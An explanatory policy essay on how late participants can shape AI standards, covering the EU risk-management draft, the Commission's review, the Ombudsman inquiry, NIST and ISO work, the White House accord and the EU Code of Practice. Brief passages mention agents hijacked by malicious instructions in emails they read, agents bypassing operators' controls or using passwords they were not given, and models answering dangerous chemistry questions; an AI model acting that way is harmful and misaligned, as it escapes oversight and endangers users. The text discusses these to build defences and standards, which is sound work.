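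Suppose an equality organisation first reads the draft in July 2026. It fears that a company selling recruitment software could choose criteria that tolerate a lot of discrimination. It therefore proposes moving one point from Annex C into clause 4.4, which contains the binding requirements on acceptability criteria.

The organisation first has to get this comment through its mirror committee. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, JTC 21 asked national bodies to ensure that comments were high-quality and reflected a national consensus, so a vague proposal may well fail there.

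The countries then vote on the draft. If they reject it, JTC 21 has to revise the text, and the organisation has a good chance of having its proposal properly discussed. If they approve it, the committee can work through the comments and accept the proposal, which would be a technical change and so require a formal vote. Or it can use the October 2025 measure to publish the draft as it is and keep the comment for the next edition.

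Under the ordinary procedure, a national body that likes most of a draft can vote yes and attach a comment. Under the exceptional procedure, voting yes makes JTC 21 more likely to defer the comment. A mirror committee that considers the change it requested essential therefore has a reason to vote no, even if it would prefer the draft to having no standard. If many countries reasoned this way, the draft would fail, and JTC 21 would lose more time than it had hoped to save.

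A comment's prospects also depend heavily on the change requested. The table compares the equality organisation's proposal with two hypothetical ones for the same draft.

| Request | If JTC 21 amends the draft | If JTC 21 defers the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reference to the trustworthiness standard | Easy to accept | JTC 21 would presumably still correct it |
| Make part of Annex C binding | Possible, but needs a formal vote | Next edition at the earliest |
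| Set maximum levels of acceptable risk | Very unlikely, because it contradicts the scope | Needs a new debate about the scope |

The first request concerns a defect in the enquiry draft. The draft refers to prEN 18229-1 as a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and makes some or all of that document's content part of its own requirements. By July 2026, Part 1 covered only logging, and the other two subjects had moved to Parts 2 and 3. A provider that followed the reference literally would miss them. Anyone can check this by comparing two titles, and no company has a reason to defend the mistake.

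Latecomers can use the same reference to influence the risk management standard indirectly, because the trustworthiness drafts were still in development after the risk management draft had gone to enquiry. If they persuade the trustworthiness working group to require better human oversight, for example, and the final risk management standard refers to that text, the requirement will apply there too. This only works for subjects that belong in the trustworthiness standards, but it avoids reopening the risk management draft.

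### Amending the draft or waiting for the next edition

CEN-CENELEC say that JTC 21 will start preparing the next version as soon as it publishes the first. Some requests would be better left for that version, when the committee can reconsider the scope and the latecomer can take part from the beginning. There may also be better evidence by then, such as records of harm that providers missed despite following the standard.

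The disadvantage is that a revision takes a long time. Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish the risk management standard in March 2027 and JTC 21 agrees on a revised text within a year, much faster than it agreed on the first. If the revision then moves as quickly as EN 18286, the Commission will cite it in about March 2029. For at least 15 months after the rules start to apply, providers could use the first edition and benefit from the presumption of conformity.

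They would also build their training, test plans and contracts with auditors around it, so they would have more reason to oppose a change to the acceptability criteria in 2029 than they have today.

Amending the draft now might add two or three months, because the committee would have to deal with the comments and hold a formal vote. On the timetable estimated above, the Commission could still cite the standard by October 2027. That would leave companies very little time to adapt, and those that had waited for the final text would have good reason to complain. The committee would also find it hard to accept one technical comment and refuse to consider a few hundred others. But it could limit itself to fixing defects that would mislead providers or leave people unprotected, and leave wording improvements for later.

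The working group on risk management has already made a similar deferral. To finish the draft sooner, it set aside some earlier contributions and planned to use them in a separate catalogue of risks, which it would start in 2026. Portail Qualité's list from July includes a checklist for AI risk management that seems to be this project. The checklist is a technical report, which gives guidance rather than requirements. The contributors may therefore see their ideas published, but in a document that no provider has to follow to get the presumption of conformity.

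A latecomer should therefore ask what will happen to its proposal if JTC 21 defers it. A promise to consider the proposal in the revision of prEN 18228 is worth more than a promise to include it in accompanying guidance. Submitting the comment during the enquiry is worthwhile in either case, because JTC 21 has promised to address deferred comments in the next version.

### The Commission's power over the drafts

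The Commission can reopen questions that a working group considers closed. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it uses this power through seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems, but do not vote or write the standards.

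In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Most newcomers would have been told by then that such questions were settled. JTC 21 had to take the findings seriously because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law's requirements.

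The Commission had a similar effect on quality management. It rejected the international management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act. The scope of prEN 18228 shows the difference most clearly, because it excludes risks to the organisation itself. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants, the bank may face lawsuits and lose customers, but the AI Act addresses the harm to the applicants. CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry as a European Standard, but EN 18286 is the standard that supports the Act's quality management requirements.

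The cybersecurity draft is the clearest example of a late change. By November 2025, the working group had finished its discussions with the other groups and sent the draft to the Commission for a preview before the enquiry. The Commission listed improvements the draft needed before it could become a harmonised standard. According to ETUC, the drafting team then began a comprehensive redraft, with another round of comments planned until the end of January 2026. An expert who joined as late as that December would have found much of the text open to change again.

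The Commission's influence is useful to latecomers because they can write to the Commission without first convincing a mirror committee. They have to show that the draft fails to do what the law requires, because the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements and CEN and CENELEC have followed the proper procedure. Arguing only that the draft is too weak is unlikely to achieve much.

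The Commission uses a checklist for this assessment, and a latecomer can base its argument on the same criteria:

- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance.
- Requirements should apply to the product's design and properties, rather than to the company's competence or resources.
- The standard should be consistent with EU law and should not reinterpret it.

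The equality organisation could use the first criterion to challenge the risk management draft. If each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, two companies could test equally biased recruitment tools and reach opposite conclusions. The drafters could reply that the criteria have to be objective, and that no single threshold makes sense for both a recruitment tool and a power station control system. The organisation would have a stronger case if it showed that two realistic sets of criteria both satisfied clause 4.4, but that one of them allowed discrimination the AI Act was meant to prevent.

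It would also have to make this argument early. In November 2025 the Commission said it would assess every requested draft before the draft's public enquiry. The Commission has therefore probably considered the acceptability criteria in prEN 18228 already, and would need a good reason to change its mind before citing the standard. A latecomer can still try to raise a problem with the trustworthiness, data and bias standards before the Commission assesses them.

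The Commission's threat to refuse citation also has limits. It has pressed CEN and CENELEC for years to finish the standards, and a refusal would prolong the gap. The AI Act lets the Commission fill such a gap with its own technical rules, called common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate and might issue guidance while they were late. A latecomer who hopes that the Commission will write something better is therefore likely to be disappointed, at least until JTC 21 has delivered a standard and the Commission has rejected it.

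### What later entrants have achieved

Many organisations outside industry have taken part in JTC 21. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. They included representatives of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI audits. SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, attended through national delegations. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights gained a more formal role through an agreement in January 2026.

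SaferAI's route is the most open to other small organisations. But a delegation has to represent a national position, so SaferAI cannot simply present its own views as the country's.

It is much harder to say what any of these organisations changed. None of the published accounts identifies a clause that JTC 21 added or rewrote at a particular late entrant's request. In its announcement of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC, the consumer organisation, with contributing "from the beginning" and arguing for clear requirements. Yet even for this early participant, the announcement does not name a provision that resulted from its work.

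The risk management draft has a whole annex on fundamental rights, a subject civil society groups had wanted JTC 21 to take seriously. The experts would have had to cover it even without those groups, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights and the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in its original request to help minimise risks to them. The Agency for Fundamental Rights had only about four months between its agreement and the enquiry draft. It may have improved the annex in that time, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

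The working group also dealt with more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions on the risk management draft. This is encouraging for latecomers because the group was willing to look again at a lot of text just before the enquiry. But the figure includes requests from members who had been there for years, and the group may have reconsidered some decisions without changing them.

The most influential organisations outside large industry mostly arrived early or took on continuing work. Small Business Standards (SBS) convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems mainly to monitor the work. A newcomer could gain more from convincing the SBS convenor or an ANEC expert than from sending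 a representative to one plenary meeting.

The Commission's influence is easier to trace. ETUC's newsletters link the cybersecurity redraft directly to the Commission's review, and the Commission has explained why it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. Civil society groups may have influenced some parts of the text just as much, but confidentiality rules make this hard for them to prove. CEN and CENELEC keep drafts private, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes.

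### Does industry dominate JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests in the committee.

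The Commission answered with the results of a survey, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. In the survey, the inclusiveness task group had asked JTC 21's members and experts in March 2025 about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The group planned to compare the answers with attendance records from plenary meetings (ETUC, 2025).

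Both accounts could be accurate. The survey counted people, and some do much more of the work than others. Suppose that 45 of 100 experts come from industry and spend ten hours a week on the standards, while the other 55 spend four hours. Industry would then supply 450 of the 670 hours, or about two-thirds, despite being in the minority. The task group asked about time commitments, so it may have the data to check this.

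It is also unclear how independent the "independents" are. An independent consultant may have no employer in the AI industry but several clients there, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. The experts also reported their own interests. The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many independents there were or how many people answered.

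The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role because its engineers know the technology and its companies will use the standards. This is reasonable, but it does not really answer a complaint about a few very large firms. A small maker of medical software and a company with thousands of AI engineers both count as industry, but they may want quite different things from a standard.

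Part of the imbalance comes from funding. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants for its standards work, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. SBS received €1.65 million for specific projects. These organisations have to divide the money between AI and everything else they follow, from machinery to building products. The grants have grown. AFNOR, the French national standards body, has also been preparing EU-funded training for current and future members of JTC 21. Training could help newcomers learn the rules, but they would still need someone to pay for their time.

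### The Ombudsman's request for more transparency

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her office noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and broader ones about how to protect fundamental rights. The broader choices were an important part of the case for openness, since the public has more reason to know who decides what discrimination is acceptable than who decides purely technical matters.

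The Commission replied that draft standards have no legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling applied only after it had cited a standard in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts or supporting documents earlier would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI.

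That last objection is convincing against a ban but not against disclosure, because a company's engineer could declare their employer and still take part. The commercial argument is stronger for the text of a draft, which CEN and CENELEC's members will later sell, than for an agenda or a list of participants. In a letter of April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public should have access to such documents, and asked for a meeting about what the Commission could require of the standards bodies.

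European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a request for the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more transparent. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

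Public minutes would probably be the most useful improvement for latecomers. The equality organisation could use them to find out why the working group had left its guidance on fundamental rights in an annex, and then decide whether to challenge that choice. It now needs a contact inside the committee to learn this, whereas the banks could go to a public mailing list to read the IETF's reasons for removing RSA key exchange. A list of the experts' affiliations would also help the organisation work out which of them might support its proposal and which had products to protect.

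Some of these changes may eventually become law. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a reform of European standardisation that would add transparency requirements and strengthen duties to include civil society, academia and small firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The reform would also set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and aim to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it is more likely to help people influence the next editions of the AI standards than amend the current drafts.

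## Can latecomers still shape standards for the most capable AI models and agents?

JTC 21's standards apply to AI systems based on what they are used for, so they mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots. Other groups are writing rules for *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose models) and *agents* (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). An agent might read a customer's email, look up the order and send a refund without anyone approving each step.

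Many of these projects are younger than the European ones, so a newcomer can sometimes still influence their scope. Some should become formal standards, while others are government guidance. The rules due soonest at the largest American developers are voluntary commitments with no public comment stage.

### Formal standards at SC 42 and INCITS

SC 42 is the subcommittee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC. A latecomer reaches its drafts through a mirror committee, as with any other ISO draft.

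In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), it covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). SC 42 discussed the proposal at its plenary that month. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on testing tools Singapore's government had already developed. If the members accept it, other countries will probably spend the next two years amending Singapore's approach.

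The scope of ISO/IEC 26200, a proposed standard for evaluating large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), is also still open. ISS, Serbia's national standards body, records that a vote on the proposal closed on 9 December 2025. Seven weeks later ISS listed it as a preliminary item, which suggests that the members were not ready to start. The proposed scope excluded proprietary models, and so most of the leading American ones. Anyone who thinks this exclusion is a mistake can still say so before drafting begins.

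Other SC 42 projects are further along, including ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of the methods and capabilities of AI systems. Resolutions from October 2024 show that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 supported a nine-month extension for that project over the United Kingdom's objection, with publication planned for 30 April 2027. If that date holds, a newcomer in December 2026 can probably change no more than a few words. A proposal for guidance on the risks of generative AI went to ballot in October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. The guidance would be a technical specification rather than a full standard.

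People who are not on SC 42 can also influence what it starts next. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, runs free AI workshops and says that several new projects have come out of them. In May 2026 the parent committee decided to survey national bodies about future work. Neither route helps with an existing draft, but a latecomer can use them to get involved early in another project.

The formal project closest to frontier safety is run by INCITS, an accredited American committee for information technology standards. It is developing a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. INCITS also runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, so the United States could later propose the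 finished text as an international standard. A group that joins the American project now might therefore influence the first draft of an international standard.

### NIST's guidance

NIST mostly publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Anyone can comment on a public draft without going through a national body, and NIST decides what to change. Its AI centre, CAISI, became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, this autumn, when the administration began to use "super intelligence" for all AI.

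Two drafts are open for comment. NIST (2026) released the first on 9 November, and comments close on 18 December. It defines terms for attacks on AI systems and agents and for the defences against them. NIST intends other standards and practice guides to use these definitions, so if the draft defines an attack on an agent too narrowly, later authors may copy the gap without noticing it.

The second, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about measuring *uplift*, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027, 90 days after publication.

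A statistician who has never attended a standards meeting could check whether a draft standard requires evaluators to report confidence intervals, and supply the wording if it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 novices a chemistry task with a model's help, and another 100 the same task with only a search engine. If 30 succeed in the first group and 20 in the second, the model seems to add ten percentage points to the success rate. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model may not have helped at all. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 4 to 16 points.

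NIST's work on agents began more recently. In January 2026 it asked developers, users and security researchers how to protect agents from attacks such as *hijacking*, in which an agent follows malicious instructions contained in data it reads (FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*). The following month it launched a wider programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gave a deadline of 9 March for responses to the January request and 2 April for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation, meaning how a computer system identifies an agent and determines what it may do.

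Anyone who missed those dates may still be in time for the important decisions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series, was still setting out design principles for NIST in late October. But public comment on an earlier NIST draft about automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, ended on 31 March.

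Some of NIST's guidance takes much less time to develop than a standard. In May, more than 400 people joined its workshop on AI incidents. By October, NIST and two other federal agencies had published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent bypasses its operator's controls during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of Task Group 8, part of NIST's AI consortium, gave feedback on them. An organisation outside the consortium could easily have first heard of the practices when they were published.

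A latecomer could still influence the broader guidance. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse and malfunctions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will also set up a community of interest, with workshops and exercises, to identify gaps and inform later publications.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor. A committee of each company's board oversees all of this.

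The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have what the White House called "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

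These are standards only in the loose sense of company rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, although the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. One company could therefore count every attempt by an agent to use a password it was not given, while another counts only successful attempts. Their results would not be comparable, even if both companies had minimum standards in place by the deadline.

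The public has no formal way to comment on these rules. The task force is due to consult consumer and public interest groups, among others. Its report is due within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or around 1 February, the day after the companies' deadline. Groups that raise a concern only with the task force may be too late to influence the first version.

The auditors are in a better position. They need criteria for judging the controls, and a company whose own criteria are missing or too imprecise may adopt its auditor's. An auditor hired on the last day would have a month to suggest criteria. But each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is fixed for finishing the audits.

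| Text | Drafters | Status | Latest reported step | Next date and way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, testing generative AI | SC 42, from Singapore's proposal | Proposed formal standard | Discussion in April 2026 | Mirror committee now; public comment at the enquiry |
| ISO/IEC 26200, evaluating language models | None yet | Preliminary item | Return to the preliminary stage by January 2026 | National body, before a new proposal |
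| ISO/IEC 42102, taxonomy | SC 42 | Formal standard in development | Extension | Publication planned for 30 April 2027; national vote |
| Framework for frontier AI risks | INCITS | Formal US standard in development | Open call in June 2026 | Joining the committee |
| Terms for attacks on AI and agents | NIST | Guidance | Public draft in November 2026 | Anyone, until 18 December 2026 |
| Evaluating uplift | CAISSI | Guidance | Public draft in November 2026 | Anyone, until 22 February 2027 |
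| Revised guide to incident response | NIST | Guidance | Plan | Community of interest or NIST's consortium |
| Minimum internal standards | The six companies | Voluntary commitment | Agreement on dates in December 2026 | 31 January 2027; no public comment stage |

### How the EU's Code of Practice changed between drafts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a better idea of what late comments can achieve than these texts do, because it has gone through several public versions and none of them has yet. This voluntary code explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, and they can rely on it until a harmonised standard for their models exists. Its safety chapter applies to models with *systemic risk*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations,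 plus any others the Commission designates.

The Commission's AI Office organised the work on the Code, and independent experts led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up. They saw a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July, about two months late. Each round of comments was short, and someone who first read the Code in its third draft had 19 days to respond.

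Three of its safety provisions fared quite differently.

The Code's most important feature, that each company must write its own safety framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, hardly changed from the first draft to the last. In the final version, the company also defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the Code's requirements and the AI Office's supervision. A participant who wanted the Code to set the same limits for every company was asking to change its basic design.

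The provision on outside testing became more specific. The first draft called for independent experts in fairly general terms. The final Code requires outside evaluators to test a model before its release, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days.

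The first draft of the Code named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. By the third draft, discrimination was only on a list of additional risks that companies might consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final Code did not restore discrimination to the main list, but it requires companies to look for systemic risks to fundamental rights as part of their assessment.

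This last change is the best evidence that objections to a nearly finished draft had some effect. The objectors got part of what they wanted within four months, while several large developers were pressing for a lighter text. But many of the objectors had been involved since the negotiations on the law, so they were not newcomers. The drafters also did not publish a reply to each comment, as an ISO committee must for national bodies, so there is no way to trace the new wording to a particular submission. The AI Office may have decided independently that the third draft did not fit the AI Act well enough.

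The evidence is even weaker for the other two provisions. More precise wording on evaluators could have come from specialists, companies that wanted clear exceptions, or the drafters themselves. Improvements that followed a consultation did not necessarily come from latecomers.

### Groups that supply text and tests

Specialist groups have sometimes drafted material before a committee asked for it. In October 2024, the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit, published a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. It put the catalogue in the public domain so that standards writers could copy from it. This is a sensible approach for a small organisation because it can offer the same text to several committees. But a committee can use the text without acknowledging it, which leaves the group with little to show a funder.

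SaferAI, which takes part in JTC 21 through national delegations, has also helped analyze the drafts. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, co-written by James Gealy of SaferAI, maps the actions of agents to the laws and draft standards that apply to them. One of its recommendations is to limit an agent's permissions outside the model. If an agent only needs to read email, the mail system should refuse its requests to delete anything. Instructing the model not to delete messages is weaker, because a malicious email might cause the model to ignore the instruction. A committee could turn the recommended limit into a requirement with a simple test.

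Companies supply measurements too. Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, under a partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025. It has 600 questions on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they often answered questions they had themselves identified as possibly dangerous (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). If NIST later needs an example of a chemistry test, a newcomer with a better one would have to displace DualChem, which comes from a partner NIST has worked with for well over a year.

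Government institutes can test some models before release, an advantage that most specialist groups cannot match. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards. CAISI used this experience when it wrote the ten practices for AI incidents. Outside researchers can test only what a company releases or agrees to share, so their evidence on the newest models will usually arrive later.

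The published record shows what these groups offered much more clearly than what the committees accepted. No public document identifies a sentence that a standards body took from the catalogue or the paper on agents. The record is clearer for the ten practices because CAISSI helped write them.

### The case that the field is still open

People who encourage newcomers to join standards committees usually point out that few drafts cover frontier models, the committees lack experts, and the technology changes faster than the standards.

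Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, so a new group could waste months finding out which ones matter. But most of these standards don't address the dangers of frontier models, and the INCITS framework seems to have few direct competitors in that area. The overview of frameworks for trust in agents is still unfinished. ITU's *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025) informed SC 42 that ITU experts were starting to survey them.

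Expertise is scarce. A report for NIST lists testing methods, risk management, security and even terminology among the areas that urgently need standards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing agents takes deep technical knowledge that governments struggle to afford. Under the Code's second exception on outside testing, a company can more easily release a model without outside evaluators when qualified ones are scarce. A group that becomes qualified and answers the public call makes that exception harder to use, even though the Code's text stays the same.

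Rapid change helps latecomers less than one might expect, although it does produce new evidence that could reopen a closed issue. For example, Nannini and colleagues describe a survey of attacks on agents and a list of the ten main security risks, both of which came out after the drafting cycle of the European cybersecurity standard. As of January 2026, the working documents did not reflect them.

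But someone has to bring it to the committee in a usable form, and the committee has to have time for it. Unlike a new generation of mobile networks, a new AI model does not lead to a new set of drafts. Developers may also release several generations of models within the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for a project. If the committee accepts a latecomer's 2026 test results in 2028, those results may describe models that nobody uses any more. Proposals about how to test models will probably stay useful longer than proposals about what today's models can do.

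### The case that companies have already set the terms

The opposing argument is that companies made the main choices before any committee met. Anthropic published its first framework for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In all three frameworks, the company decides which capabilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and adds safeguards when a model gets close to having them.

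The Code's first draft came six months after the last of these, and under it each company also had to write a framework. INCITS called for participants 33 months after Anthropic published the first version of its framework. Even someone who joined the INCITS committee in its first week would meet colleagues who had worked with such frameworks for years. These colleagues can offer tested wording, while a newcomer who prefers a different structure has to write the wording from scratch.

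Commercial interests add to this advantage. Companies have hired staff and built tests around their own thresholds, so they have reason to resist a common limit that would make them start again. American policy also favours them, since NIST wants industry to lead the development of agent standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, has urged policymakers to encourage this approach. The association also sponsors INCITS. Sponsorship does not give it control of the text, but it would help a civil society group to find out early who is paying for the editors' time.

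Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the discretion the EU's AI Act leaves to developers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on agents. They also trace part of the problem to the law itself, which is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. But an agent's risks can change when it gains access to new tools or combines old ones in unexpected ways. Because the assumption is built into the law, no standards working group can fully correct it, even if its members joined at the start.

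However, the argument is weaker for agents than for frontier models. The early frameworks concentrated on catastrophic capabilities, such as help with weapons. They offered much less guidance on how an agent should identify itself to a bank's computer, or which records an investigator needs after an agent has deleted the wrong files. Committees have to find most of that text elsewhere. The companies' frameworks also differ in their thresholds and tests, so a common standard would require changes to at least some of them.

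The companies have the most influence over who sets the limits. In both the Code and the accord, developers keep much of that power. I expect a newcomer to the INCITS project would have trouble changing this, but the project's first full draft will be a useful test. If the draft sets common thresholds, or at least a common procedure for choosing them, the frameworks were less binding than they look. If it leaves each developer to define its own, a latecomer could still ask for something smaller, such as a requirement to publish the thresholds before testing begins. Outsiders could then see whether a company had raised a limit after its model exceeded it.
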